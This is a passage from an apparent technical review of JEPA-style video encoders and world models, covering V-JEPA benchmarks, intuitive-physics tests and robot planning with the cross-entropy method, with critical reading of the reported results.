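The team trained V-JEPA on two million public videos. With the encoder frozen, its largest model scored 72.2% on Something-Something-v2, a collection of short clips labeled by action, such as "throwing something", without identifying the object. The other methods in the comparison scored about six points lower.

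That lead says little about pixels versus representations, because the methods differed in many other ways. Bardes and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they trained the same network on the same videos with each kind of target and tuned each version separately:

| Test | Predicting pixels | Predicting representations |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 (activities such as kayaking) | 68.6% | 73.7% |
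| ImageNet (objects in photographs) | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Something-Something-v2 (movements) | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Kinetics-400, with the whole network retrained on labels | 85.4% | 85.6% |

Predicting representations helped with activities that are often recognizable from a single frame, but barely helped with movements. This result supports LeCun's central argument much less than the 26-point gap in the I-JEPA test does, and it comes from video, the kind of data he cares about most.

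### V-JEPA 2

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, kept this method and enlarged everything else. The training collection grew from 2 million to 22 million samples, and the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters. The team did not sample the million hours of video evenly:

| Source | Hours | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M (YouTube tutorials) | 134,000 | 31.8% |
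| ImageNet (photographs, shown as still videos) | none | 25.0% |
| Kinetics (human activities) | 614 | 18.8% |
| YT-Temporal-1B (general YouTube videos) | 1.6 million | 18.8% |
| Something-Something-v2 (hand movements) | 168 | 5.6% |

Most of V-JEPA 2's million hours of training video come from a source that supplied less than a fifth of the training samples. The team filtered that source, keeping scenes similar to those in the training sets of Kinetics, Something-Something-v2 and two other collections that it later used for testing. It excluded the test videos themselves. The filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, but it means the model learned from video that people had selected with these tasks in mind.

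Pretraining had two main stages. For the first 240,000 steps, the model trained on 16-frame clips at 256 by 256 pixels. For the last 12,000 steps, it trained on clips of up to 64 frames, about 16 seconds, at up to 384 by 384 pixels. Using the longer, higher-resolution clips from the start would have taken one GPU about 60 years, and the two-stage schedule cut this by a factor of 8.4.

Average accuracy over six recognition tasks rose from 84.2% to 88.2%. More data added 1.0 percentage point, a larger encoder 1.5, longer training 0.8, and longer, sharper clips 0.7. The gains were steady but small for an elevenfold increase in data and a threefold increase in encoder size.

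#### Recognising movements

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with other frozen encoders by training the same four-layer probe on each. This probe is more powerful than a linear one, so the scores measure what a small network can extract from the encoders' features, including information a linear probe could miss.

| Encoder | Learned from | Something-Something-v2 | Kinetics-400 | ImageNet |
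|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Video and photographs | 75.3% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| InternVideo2 | Mainly video with text | 69.7% | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| Perception Encoder | Images with text | 55.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| SigLIP2 | Images with text | 49.9% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| DINOv2 | Images | 50.7% | 83.6% | 86.1% |

V-JEPA 2 is clearly ahead on movements, and a higher-resolution version reached 77.3%. On objects and activities, models that learned from captions usually do better. The encoders had different training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the JEPA objective. It includes DINOv2 but not its successor DINOv3, one of the strongest image encoders of 2026, which came out after V-JEPA 2.

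#### Predicting the next action

Epic-Kitchens-100 contains 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view. A model is given video that ends one second before an action starts and must predict the action, such as "wash sink", from 3,568 possibilities. Because several actions may be plausible, the score is how often the right one is among the model's top five guesses, averaged over types of action.

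V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, against 27.6% for the previous best, an 8-billion-parameter system built on a language model. This is probably its most impressive perception result, since the task is close to what a world model is meant to do. But its accuracy falls quickly as it predicts further ahead. In a later comparison by Chen and colleagues at Meta, it scored 28.6% at two seconds, 19.3% at four and 8.2% at ten. Assran and colleagues also point out that every video shows a kitchen and every answer comes from a fixed list.

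#### Answering questions about video

V-JEPA 2 does not process language, so to test it on questions, the team connected its encoder to an LLM and trained the combination on images and videos with text. With the same 7-billion-parameter LLM and the same 18 million examples, V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% over seven tests, compared with 49.1% for the best of three image encoders. Its lead was largest on questions about the order and timing of events. These results surprised many in the field, who had assumed that an encoder needed to learn from captions to work well with an LLM.

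With 88.5 million examples and an 8-billion-parameter LLM, the average rose to 59.5%, against 56.7% for PerceptionLM, the best earlier system of that size. PerceptionLM still scored higher on two of the seven tests. The other models all had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the result doesn't show how V-JEPA 2 compares with the much larger multimodal models of 2026, which accept text, images and often video. Since an LLM produces the answers, the result is better evidence for using a JEPA as an LLM's visual encoder than for replacing LLMs.

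### V-JEPA 2.1 and fine detail

An encoder that recognises "pouring something" may still be poor at locating the edge of the glass. TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) describes how hard it is to learn both the overall motion of a scene and the local structure that tracking requires. V-JEPA 2's loss applies only to hidden patches, so it does not directly train the representation of a visible patch to describe what is at that spot.

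*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the loss to visible patches as well. It also applies the loss at several intermediate layers of the encoder, uses a shared system of tokenizers for images and videos, and trains a larger model on more data.

Scores for recognising whole scenes barely changed with V-JEPA 2.1. The Something-Something-v2 score rose from 77.3% to 77.7%, and the action anticipation score from 39.7% to 40.8%. The changes seem to matter more for tasks that depend on position. A linear probe estimated distances in indoor scenes with a typical error of 0.307 metres, and robots using the new encoder succeeded at grasping 20 percentage points more often than with the robot version of V-JEPA 2. DINOv3 is the natural comparison because it is also designed to produce detailed local features. Until someone tests both models under the same conditions,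 V-JEPA 2.1's gains are best read as improvements over V-JEPA 2.

### VL-JEPA and the meaning of an answer

VL-JEPA, which Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025) built at Meta, predicts representations of text, while the other models predict representations of images. Suppose someone asks what will happen when they flip a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right but share no words, so a model that predicts tokens has to learn each wording separately. If a text encoder gives the two answers similar representations, a single prediction can be close to both.

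VL-JEPA uses a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder for the video. A predictor takes the video's representation and a question and predicts the representation of the answer. To answer a multiple-choice question, the system picks the option whose representation is nearest to the prediction. A separate decoder turns the prediction into words only when text is needed. On videos averaging six minutes, decoding only when the prediction had changed cut decoding operations by a factor of about 2.85 with no loss of quality. That would be useful in smart glasses, which have to process video all day on a small battery.

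The most informative experiment compares this method with ordinary token prediction. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same frozen vision encoder, data and number of training steps, but VL-JEPA had half as many trainable parameters. The two performed about equally after 500,000 examples. By 15 million, VL-JEPA had a caption score of 14.8, against 7.1 for the token model, and its top five predictions included the right action 41.0% of the time, against 27.2%. This supports LeCun's idea in a setting where he usually concedes that generative models work well, though both models were small by the standards of 2026.

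The finished VL-JEPA has 1.6 billion parameters. Before any training on question answering, it averaged 52.5% on eight video classification tests, against 44.7% for the Perception Encoder, but it was weaker on categories that depend mainly on appearance. It ranked in the middle on four tests of answering questions about images. It scored 61.5% on GQA, which tests reasoning about scenes, while the older InternVL-Chat scored 66.6%. Chen and colleagues chose tests that need perception more than knowledge, and the models they compared it with date mostly from 2023 and 2024. These scores give no reason to expect VL-JEPA to match current multimodal models at open-ended questions.

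VL-JEPA is also built partly from an LLM. Its predictor starts from eight layers of Meta's Llama 3.2, and starting from random parameters instead lowered question-answering accuracy by 1.9 points. To prevent collapse, it uses contrastive training with negatives, which LeCun advises against. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) has since reported that a vision-language model trained without negatives did better than contrastive training on tasks that need fine visual detail.

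### Measuring surprise

Recognising a movement doesn't require understanding what is physically possible. To test for that understanding, researchers borrow a method from infant psychology called **violation of expectation**. Babies watch two nearly identical scenes, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and vanishing. If they look longer at the impossible one, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to still exist.

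Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this to V-JEPA, with prediction error in place of looking time. The predictor takes the representation of the past few frames and predicts that of the frames that follow. The surprise at time t is the distance between this prediction and what the target encoder computes from the real frames:

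Sₜ = ‖predicted futureₜ − actual futureₜ‖₁

The test slides this window along both videos and averages the model's surprise over each. The model passes if the impossible video has the higher average. The test needs no extra training or labels, and guessing would score 50%.

Surprise has to be compared between matched videos because the difference is small. In tests of object permanence, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. It varied by more than that between scenes of the same kind, since busy scenes are harder to predict than empty ones, and matching the videos cancels out this variation. For judging a single video, the highest surprise at any moment works better than the average because it picks out the moment when an object vanishes.

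V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the multimodal models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored only slightly better than networks with random parameters. On a larger hidden set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA made fewer errors than people recruited online, both on pairs and on single videos.

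A version of the model trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics through general learning. This challenges the view that this knowledge must be built in, as some psychologists believe it is in babies.

V-JEPA did well at detecting when an object vanished, jumped to another place or changed shape, but no better than untrained networks at detecting when objects passed through each other or failed to react to a collision. Garrido and colleagues suggest several causes, including the low frame rate, the rarity of collisions in the training videos and a memory of only three or four seconds. They also suggest that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025)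 takes up the same concern.

The comparison with multimodal models was also uneven. V-JEPA was scored on its internal prediction errors, while the multimodal models had to identify the impossible video in words. Gemini did not choose a video in 10% to 15% of cases, and these counted as errors. For each principle, the team reported each model's score with the amount of past video that worked best for it, so the results show performance under favourable settings.

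### The harder test, IntPhys 2

Four months later, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) published a harder test, *IntPhys 2*. They used a video-game engine to make 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. Objects stay out of view for longer than in earlier tests. The scenes cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other.

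Each scene has four videos, in two pairs. In one scene, for example, a ball rolls along a clear path in the first pair, and a brick blocks the path in the second. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement is always wrong.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not in this comparison | 96.4% | 92.4% |
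| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

V-JEPA's accuracy fell from near perfect in simple scenes to near chance in realistic ones, so whatever it learned about objects in the simple scenes doesn't carry over reliably. Bordes and colleagues think memory is an important reason, because a model that processes a few seconds at a time loses track of an object that stays hidden for longer. Accuracy was also close to chance when the camera stood still, so camera movement alone can't explain the drop.

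V-JEPA 2 has the highest score of any model, but it leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.9 points on the main set and by 0.3 points, or one video out of 344, on the held-out set. The test methods also differed, since people and multimodal models judged one video at a time, while Bordes and colleagues tested the video-prediction models on matched pairs as well as single videos. The video-prediction models' accuracy was even closer to chance on single videos. The multimodal models' results depended heavily on the wording of the question, and the table gives the best of several attempts.

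The first column of the table weakens an earlier conclusion by Garrido and colleagues, who had compared V-JEPA with only one pixel-predicting model, VideoMAEv2. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, scored 85.4% on the same simple scenes, almost level with V-JEPA 2. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos as a pixel predictor because the compressed space it predicts in is designed for turning predictions back into pixels. It also trained directly on predicting the future, whereas VideoMAEv2 trained on filling in hidden patches. A generative model can evidently pass the original test, so predicting abstract representations isn't the only way to learn this much physics.

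### Pascale Fung's comparison with LLMs

In July 2026 AMI's chief research and innovation officer, Pascale Fung, gave an invited talk at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reproduces it in Chinese. Fung argued that LLMs can learn physics textbooks without understanding the physical world, and presented results from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | People | LLMs and multimodal models |
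|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPHY | Physical reasoning and control in simulations | 64.7% | Claude 41.2%, Gemini Pro 35.2%, GPT-4o lower |
| IntPhys 2 | Judging whether events are possible | Nearly perfect | 55.6% at most |
| PhysBench | 10,000 multiple-choice questions about objects and their behaviour | 95.9% | Under 52% |
| PAI-Bench | Over 1,000 questions about videos, including robots and driving | 93.2% | About 65% |
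| WorldPrediction | Finding or ordering the steps of a long task | Nearly perfect | 50% at most |

People score far higher than the models on every line, which supports Fung's claim that the tested models had a serious weakness. The figures provide much less evidence about JEPAs, because in this part of the talk Fung compared a JEPA with the other models only on IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by 1.9 points.

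The models were also old by July 2026. The 55.6% on IntPhys 2 matches the score of a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash from the first half of 2025, and GPT-4o dates from May 2024. Leiphone gives no version numbers for Claude or Gemini Pro. The results therefore don't show whether the multimodal models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

Chen and colleagues provide a second direct comparison, on a different part of WorldPrediction. A model receives a picture from before an action and one from after it, then has to pick the video of that action from four candidates. VL-JEPA scored 65.7%, ahead of Gemini 2.0 at 55.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 53.3% and GPT-4o at 52.0%. The margin is wider than on IntPhys 2, but those three models received only captions written by another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, instead of the pictures and videos. Qwen scored 57.0% working directly from the images.

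## How does a robot plan with a learned world model, and how well does it work?

The perception tests measure what an encoder has learned, but a robot also has to choose actions. To choose them, it needs a predictor that takes actions as input and a search that compares possible actions before the arm moves. The main JEPA planners since 2024 have used much the same search, and one round is simple enough to work through by hand.

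### The planning loop

Suppose someone gives a robot arm a photograph showing where its gripper should end up. Assran and colleagues built V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, to plan as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a representation z₀ and the goal photograph into a representation z_g.
2. The planner samples hundreds of action sequences, each T actions long. It draws every number in a sequence from its own bell curve, which starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
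3. For each sequence, the predictor computes the representation after the first action, uses that prediction as the starting point for the second action, and so on. This chain of predictions is a **rollout**.
4. The planner gives each sequence an energy, which is the distance between the end of its rollout and the goal.
5. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest energy, refits the bell curves to them and samples again. After a fixed number of rounds, the means of the bell curves are the plan.
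6. The robot carries out the first action in the plan. The camera takes a new image, and the procedure starts again from step 1.

The energy in step 4 is:

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖₁

Here ẑ_T is the last predicted representation, and the formula adds up the absolute differences between its numbers and those of the goal. Steps 2 to 5 are the **cross-entropy method** (CEM). Repeating the cycle after each action makes the method a form of model-predictive control (MPC).

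The loop uses no reward and no policy trained for the task. A new task needs only a new photograph, and the networks stay as they are. Researchers call this **zero-shot** planning.

### One round by hand

In a simple example, a gripper on a rail starts at position 0 and must reach position 3. The representation is the gripper's position. Each action adds its value to that position, and the world model predicts the result perfectly. The planner samples six sequences of two actions each and keeps the best two sequences.

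| Sequence | First action | Second action | Predicted position | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | **1.0** |
| C | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | **0.6** |
| E | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

B and D end closest to the goal, so the planner averages their actions. The new mean is (1.2 + 0.9)/2 = 1.05 for the first action and (0.8 + 1.5)/2 = 1.15 for the second. The average plan now moves the gripper to 2.2, which is 0.8 units from the goal, compared with 3 units before this round.

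The standard deviations have also shrunk, from 1 to 0.15 for the first action and 0.35 for the second. This focuses the search but can stop it too early. With such narrow curves, a new sequence would have to be about two standard deviations from the average to reach the goal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a common remedy, blending the new variances with the old ones. If the planner gives the old variance 75% of the weight, both standard deviations stay near 0.9, and the next round can still explore.

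Suppose that after several rounds the plan is two moves of 1.5. The robot makes only the first move. If the gripper sticks and travels 1.2, the next camera image shows this, and the planner starts again from 1.2. Replanning can correct for a model that gets the direction right but the distance wrong. V-JEPA 2-AC needs this correction. In one test, the energy was lowest for a gripper move of about 5 cm, although reaching the goal would have taken 10 cm.

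In the real system, each action has seven numbers, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. The representation is a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or about 360,000 in all.

### DINO-WM: planning on borrowed features

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) showed that this kind of planning can work with an encoder that was never trained on the robot's world. It uses a frozen copy of DINOv2, the image encoder from the earlier comparisons, which turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers. The predictor receives these lists for the last few frames, with the action attached to each list, and predicts the lists for the next frame. DINO-WM has the structure of a JEPA world model, but it trains only the predictor instead of training the encoder and predictor together.

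The training data consists of recorded movements with their actions. It contains no rewards and no demonstrations by experts. The team tested the planner in simulation on 50 pairs of start and goal images for each of four tasks:

| Model | Maze | Wall with a door | Arm reaching | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% |
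| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Push-T, the agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation, and every goal was reachable within 25 steps. DreamerV3 matched DINO-WM at navigation, but DINO-WM did far better when the outcome depended on contact between objects. DINO-WM also came closest to the goal in two tasks with deformable materials, arranging a rope and sweeping particles into a square, although with only ten trials each.

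The comparison puts DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage because they normally learn from rewards, and here they got none. Zhou and colleagues themselves attribute TD-MPC2's zeros to the missing rewards. The table is therefore good evidence that a useful planner can work without rewards, but weaker evidence about which model is best when rewards are available.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real arms

Assran and colleagues applied the method to physical robots, which must handle slipping objects and clutter that simulators don't fully reproduce. They froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people operate Franka arms by remote control. They used both successful and failed attempts, because a model can still learn from a failed grasp what closing the gripper does.

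The training loss has two parts. In one, the predictor always starts from real frames and predicts the next representation. In the other, it has to predict two steps ahead from its own output, which makes it less sensitive to its own errors.

The team then tested the model on Franka arms in two labs, neither of which appears in Droid. Each arm had a single ordinary, uncalibrated camera. On the simplest task, moving the gripper to a point, the arm ended up within 4 cm of its goal. The harder tasks involved a cup or a box. The team compared the model with Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that imitates recorded human actions, which they had trained further on all of Droid. The table averages ten trials per task in each lab.

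| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp the cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp the box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding the cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding the box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place the cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place the box | 65% | 10% |

These results are strong for a model trained on no data from either room, but they are imprecise. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The measured rate was higher for placing a box than for grasping one, even though placing requires grasping. The two tasks used different goal images, and chance could account for part of the gap.

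The pick-and-place scores also depend on a person having divided the task into stages. The planner received three goal photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. It worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

#### Sixteen seconds against four minutes

Assran and colleagues trained the video generator Cosmos further on Droid, then ran the same search with it. Both planners planned one action ahead and ran on the same graphics processor.

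| In the second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences per round | 800 | 80 |
| Rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Reach a point | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp the cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp the box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place the cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place the box | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, or one every 2 milliseconds. Cosmos evaluated 800 in four minutes, or one every 0.3 seconds. Cosmos therefore took about 150 times as long per candidate, though only 15 times as long in total. This is the best practical support so far for the argument that a planner shouldn't use computation to generate detail.

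It is weaker evidence that representations lead to better decisions. The planner compared a tenth as many candidates when using Cosmos, and as far as Assran and colleagues knew, nobody had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before. A generative model designed for control might do much better.

Sixteen seconds per action is also slow for a robot, since a pick-and-place task with 18 actions takes nearly five minutes of planning. Zholus and colleagues have since cut the time for the largest RoboJEPA to several seconds per plan by connecting the robot to a cluster of GPUs and reusing computations from earlier frames. They still don't consider this real-time.

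#### Where the camera stands

V-JEPA 2-AC receives actions as movements along axes fixed to the robot's base, such as 5 cm to the left. That movement goes left across the picture if the camera is behind the arm, but right if the camera faces it. The model isn't given the camera's position, so it has to infer it from the image. Often the robot's base isn't in view, and then the image isn't enough to determine the camera's position and the predictions can be wrong.

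Assran and colleagues dealt with this by trying camera positions by hand until one worked well across all their experiments. "Zero-shot" therefore means they didn't retrain the networks for the new labs, although they did adjust the camera.

Goal photographs also take work to make. For theirs, Zholus and colleagues ran the arm through a preset motion and put the object into the grasping position by hand. This is fine for an experiment, but someone who wants a robot to clear a table would rather ask it to, and the planner can't take requests in words.

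### LeWorldModel: small and trained from pixels

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC both depend on a large encoder that somebody else has already trained. *LeWorldModel* (2026), by Lucas Maes, LeCun, Balestriero and two colleagues, does without one. Its encoder and predictor learn together, directly from pixels and actions, with a loss of two terms:

L = L_pred + λ·SIGReg

L_pred is the error in predicting the next representation, and the second term is LeJEPA's penalty against collapse. According to French Tech Journal, the model has about 15 million parameters, a twentieth as many as V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor alone, and plans 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders.

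The speed likely comes from a smaller network that has fewer numbers to predict for each frame. The newsletter attributes it to predicting representations without decoding pixels, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DINO-WM doesn't decode pixels when it plans either.

The speed matters because CEM runs the model thousands of times for every action. But a small encoder trained on one set of recordings learns only from what they contain, while DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 were trained on huge, varied datasets. LeWorldModel's approach therefore suits a setting with plenty of data from one kind of machine. A lab that wants to use a robot arm in an unfamiliar room has more reason to use a pretrained encoder.

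There is still little evidence from physical robots. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) tested LeWorldModel on a Franka arm with three cameras and 20 short tasks. Each task required the arm to match an image recorded 1.5 seconds later in the same movement, without a collision and with its seven joint angles close to the recorded ones. LeWorldModel succeeded on 10 tasks. A modified planner, which evaluates the predicted path, not only its end point, succeeded on 14. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that the approach is feasible, and 20 tasks are too few to support a much stronger claim.

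### Which design choices matter?

Basile Terver, Tsung-Yen Yang, Jean Ponce, Adrien Bardes and LeCun studied this question in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2026). According to Wang and colleagues' summary, success depends on combining action-conditioning with prediction in representation space. All the planners described so far except the one using Cosmos have both, so this helps explain why the family works but not why some members work better than others.

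#### The encoder

Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on several frozen encoders. DINO-WM's standard version kept a separate representation for each image patch, while the others compressed the whole image into one list of numbers.

| Frozen encoder | Wall with a door | Arm reaching | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one list per patch | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINO, one list per image | 58% | 60% | 44% |
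| R3M, trained for robotics | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet labels | 12% | 6% | 20% |

All four scored 94% or more in the simple maze. In the harder tasks, the version with patches did about twice as well as the most similar model, which suggests that a summary of the whole image loses information about where things are. Planning got worse when the team also trained the predictor to help reconstruct pixels.

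The choice of encoder also matters at larger scale. Zholus and colleagues first tried V-JEPA 2 as the encoder for RoboJEPA and found that results didn't improve predictably as they made the predictor bigger. The results did improve predictably when they used V-JEPA 2.1, whose training also covers the visible patches.

#### The size of the predictor

Once they had a suitable encoder, Zholus and colleagues trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured each one's average error over a nine-step rollout in scenes it had not encountered, and fitted a formula to the best results at each level of training computation C:

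L(C) = L₀ + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. Unlike in an ordinary power law, the exponent changes as C grows. The team fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. On recordings of real robots, its predictions were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for the ordinary power law.

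Lower rollout error also meant better planning, which is useful because testing a model on recordings is far easier than running thousands of trials on a robot. In simulated kitchens, models learned to reach a given pose after about 10²⁰ training operations, and to do it while holding an object after about three times as many.

The less encouraging number is L₀, the error floor, which is about 0.2 on the real recordings. RoboJEPA's error is already close to it, so more computation with the same data and training method would reduce the error only a little. Training the predictors on rollouts of ten steps instead of two, and on sharper images, lowered L₀. The longer rollouts evidently help because they train the model to predict from its own predictions, which it must do when planning.

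The largest model did best at all three tasks on a real Franka arm. It received only one photograph of the final state, unlike V-JEPA 2-AC in its pick-and-place tests.

| RoboJEPA | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

#### The search

A planner can also improve its actions by following the gradient of the energy, as LeCun proposed in 2022. Zhou and colleagues tried this with DINO-WM, but CEM gave better results. They suspect that extra regularization during training might help the gradient method.

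CEM is inefficient, though, because it starts from random movements, most of which no competent operator would consider. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) addresses this by training one model both to predict the next representation and to propose actions like those in its training data. The planner then uses the world model to evaluate the proposals. This design is close to LeCun's idea that a fast policy should give the slower planner its first guess. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success on tasks involving contact rose from 28.6% to 89.7%, and planning was 32.3 times faster.

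The gain suggests that poor candidates, as well as poor predictions, limited the earlier planners. *CriticJEPA* (2026) makes a similar claim in its subtitle, which calls world models "better critics than optimizers". But the method is less general because it needs recordings of sensible behaviour to learn proposals from, whereas DINO-WM can learn from random movements if they cover enough of what can happen.

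#### The measure of distance

Every planner here assumes that situations with similar representations are also similar for the task, but the prediction loss doesn't guarantee this. If a block is in the right place but turned the wrong way, its representation may be very close to the goal's, and the planner will then score the task as nearly complete.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) traces failures of LeWorldModel to this problem. The paper's method, SCALE, reshapes the representation space, and it raised success in both manipulation and navigation with several search methods. Planning therefore needs an energy that falls as the robot gets closer to finishing, as well as an accurate predictor.

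### The 70% result on a Franka arm

In October 2026 a report circulated that AMI's robot planner had a 70% success rate at picking up and placing objects with a Franka arm. The forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) lists the result among recent work by AMI-affiliated researchers, and notes that they used the lab's own test and compared the planner with general vision-language-action models.

The number is real, but the description is misleading. The number almost certainly comes from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, which reports 70% on the same task with the same type of arm and also includes a comparison with VLAs. French Tech Journal (2026) dates that work to April and lists its affiliations as Meta's FAIR laboratory, New York University, Mila and Brown, but not AMI. Four of its authors later listed AMI on the H-JEPA paper, which probably explains the confusion.

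Three robot-planning papers that did appear in October are a poorer match. RoboJEPA scores 67% on grasping alone and 27% on pick-and-place. H-JEPA's main result comes from a simulated maze, according to French Tech Journal. Balestriero reports planning success for LeWAM of 89.7% on tasks involving contact and 46.2% on long tasks.

#### What the robot did

The April system, HWM, received one photograph of the finished scene and the gripper's final position, and had to pick up a cup or a box and put it in the right place. V-JEPA 2-AC fails at this version of the task every time. The gripper has to go down to the cup first, which doesn't make the picture look more like the goal, so a planner that always reduces the distance to the final image never makes that move.

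HWM adds a second world model that predicts up to four seconds ahead. Each of its actions is a four-number code for a whole stretch of movement. CEM first searches for a sequence of two codes that leads to the goal. The representation predicted after the first code becomes a subgoal, and the ordinary planner searches for the small movements that reach it. Both levels replan after every step. The two models were trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings.

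| | Goal | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | One image | 0% | 0% |
| HWM | One image | 70% | 60% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Subgoal image added by a person | 80% | 80% |
| HWM | Subgoal image added by a person | 80% | 80% |
| π0.5-DROID, a VLA | Words | 68% | 36% |

In the third row, a person supplied an image of the grasp, and the original planner succeeded 80% of the time with no change to its world model. The model's predictions were therefore already good enough, but the planner lacked a sensible intermediate goal. HWM finds one by itself in most cases. Its remaining failures came mainly from near misses and errors in judging depth.

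#### How solid is the number?

The 70% success rate is for the cup alone, and the average across both objects is 65%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, but these were ten arrangements repeated five times each, and the outcomes within an arrangement were very consistent. The cup result is therefore closer to seven successes in ten independent trials than to 35 in 50, so the true rate for new arrangements could be considerably lower or higher.

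HWM beat the VLA by only one success in 50 trials on the cup, but by much more on the box, with 30 successes against 18. However, the VLA received an instruction in words while HWM received a picture of the exact result, so the two systems weren't solving quite the same problem.

The jump from 0% to 70% is more reliable evidence, because the two planners used the same architecture and training data for the lower-level model. It shows that planning at two levels solves a problem that planning at one level doesn't. Investors can infer from it that AMI has hired people who can do this work, but not what those people have built since joining.

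### Learning actions from unlabelled video

Every planner described so far learned from recordings that include the robot's actions. V-JEPA 2-AC trained on 62 hours of these recordings, while its encoder trained on a million hours of video. If a model could infer the actions in ordinary video, it could learn their effects from that much larger collection.

The usual approach adds a network that looks at two successive frames and infers a code for what happened between them. The predictor then has to get from the first frame to the second with the help of the code:

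uₜ = Inv(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

ŝₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, uₜ)

Here sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the representations of the two frames, and uₜ is the code, or **latent action**, which nobody labels. The two networks learn together, and the only measure of success is the predictor's accuracy.

Suppose a cup slides along a table from position 2 to position 5. A useful code would be +3, for "three to the right", because applying it to a cup at position 1 correctly gives 4. But the network could instead use the code 5, the cup's final position. The predictor could then copy the code and make perfect predictions in training without learning how a movement changes a scene, so it would be useless for planning. Researchers prevent this by limiting how much information the code can carry, as LeCun proposed for the latent variable z.

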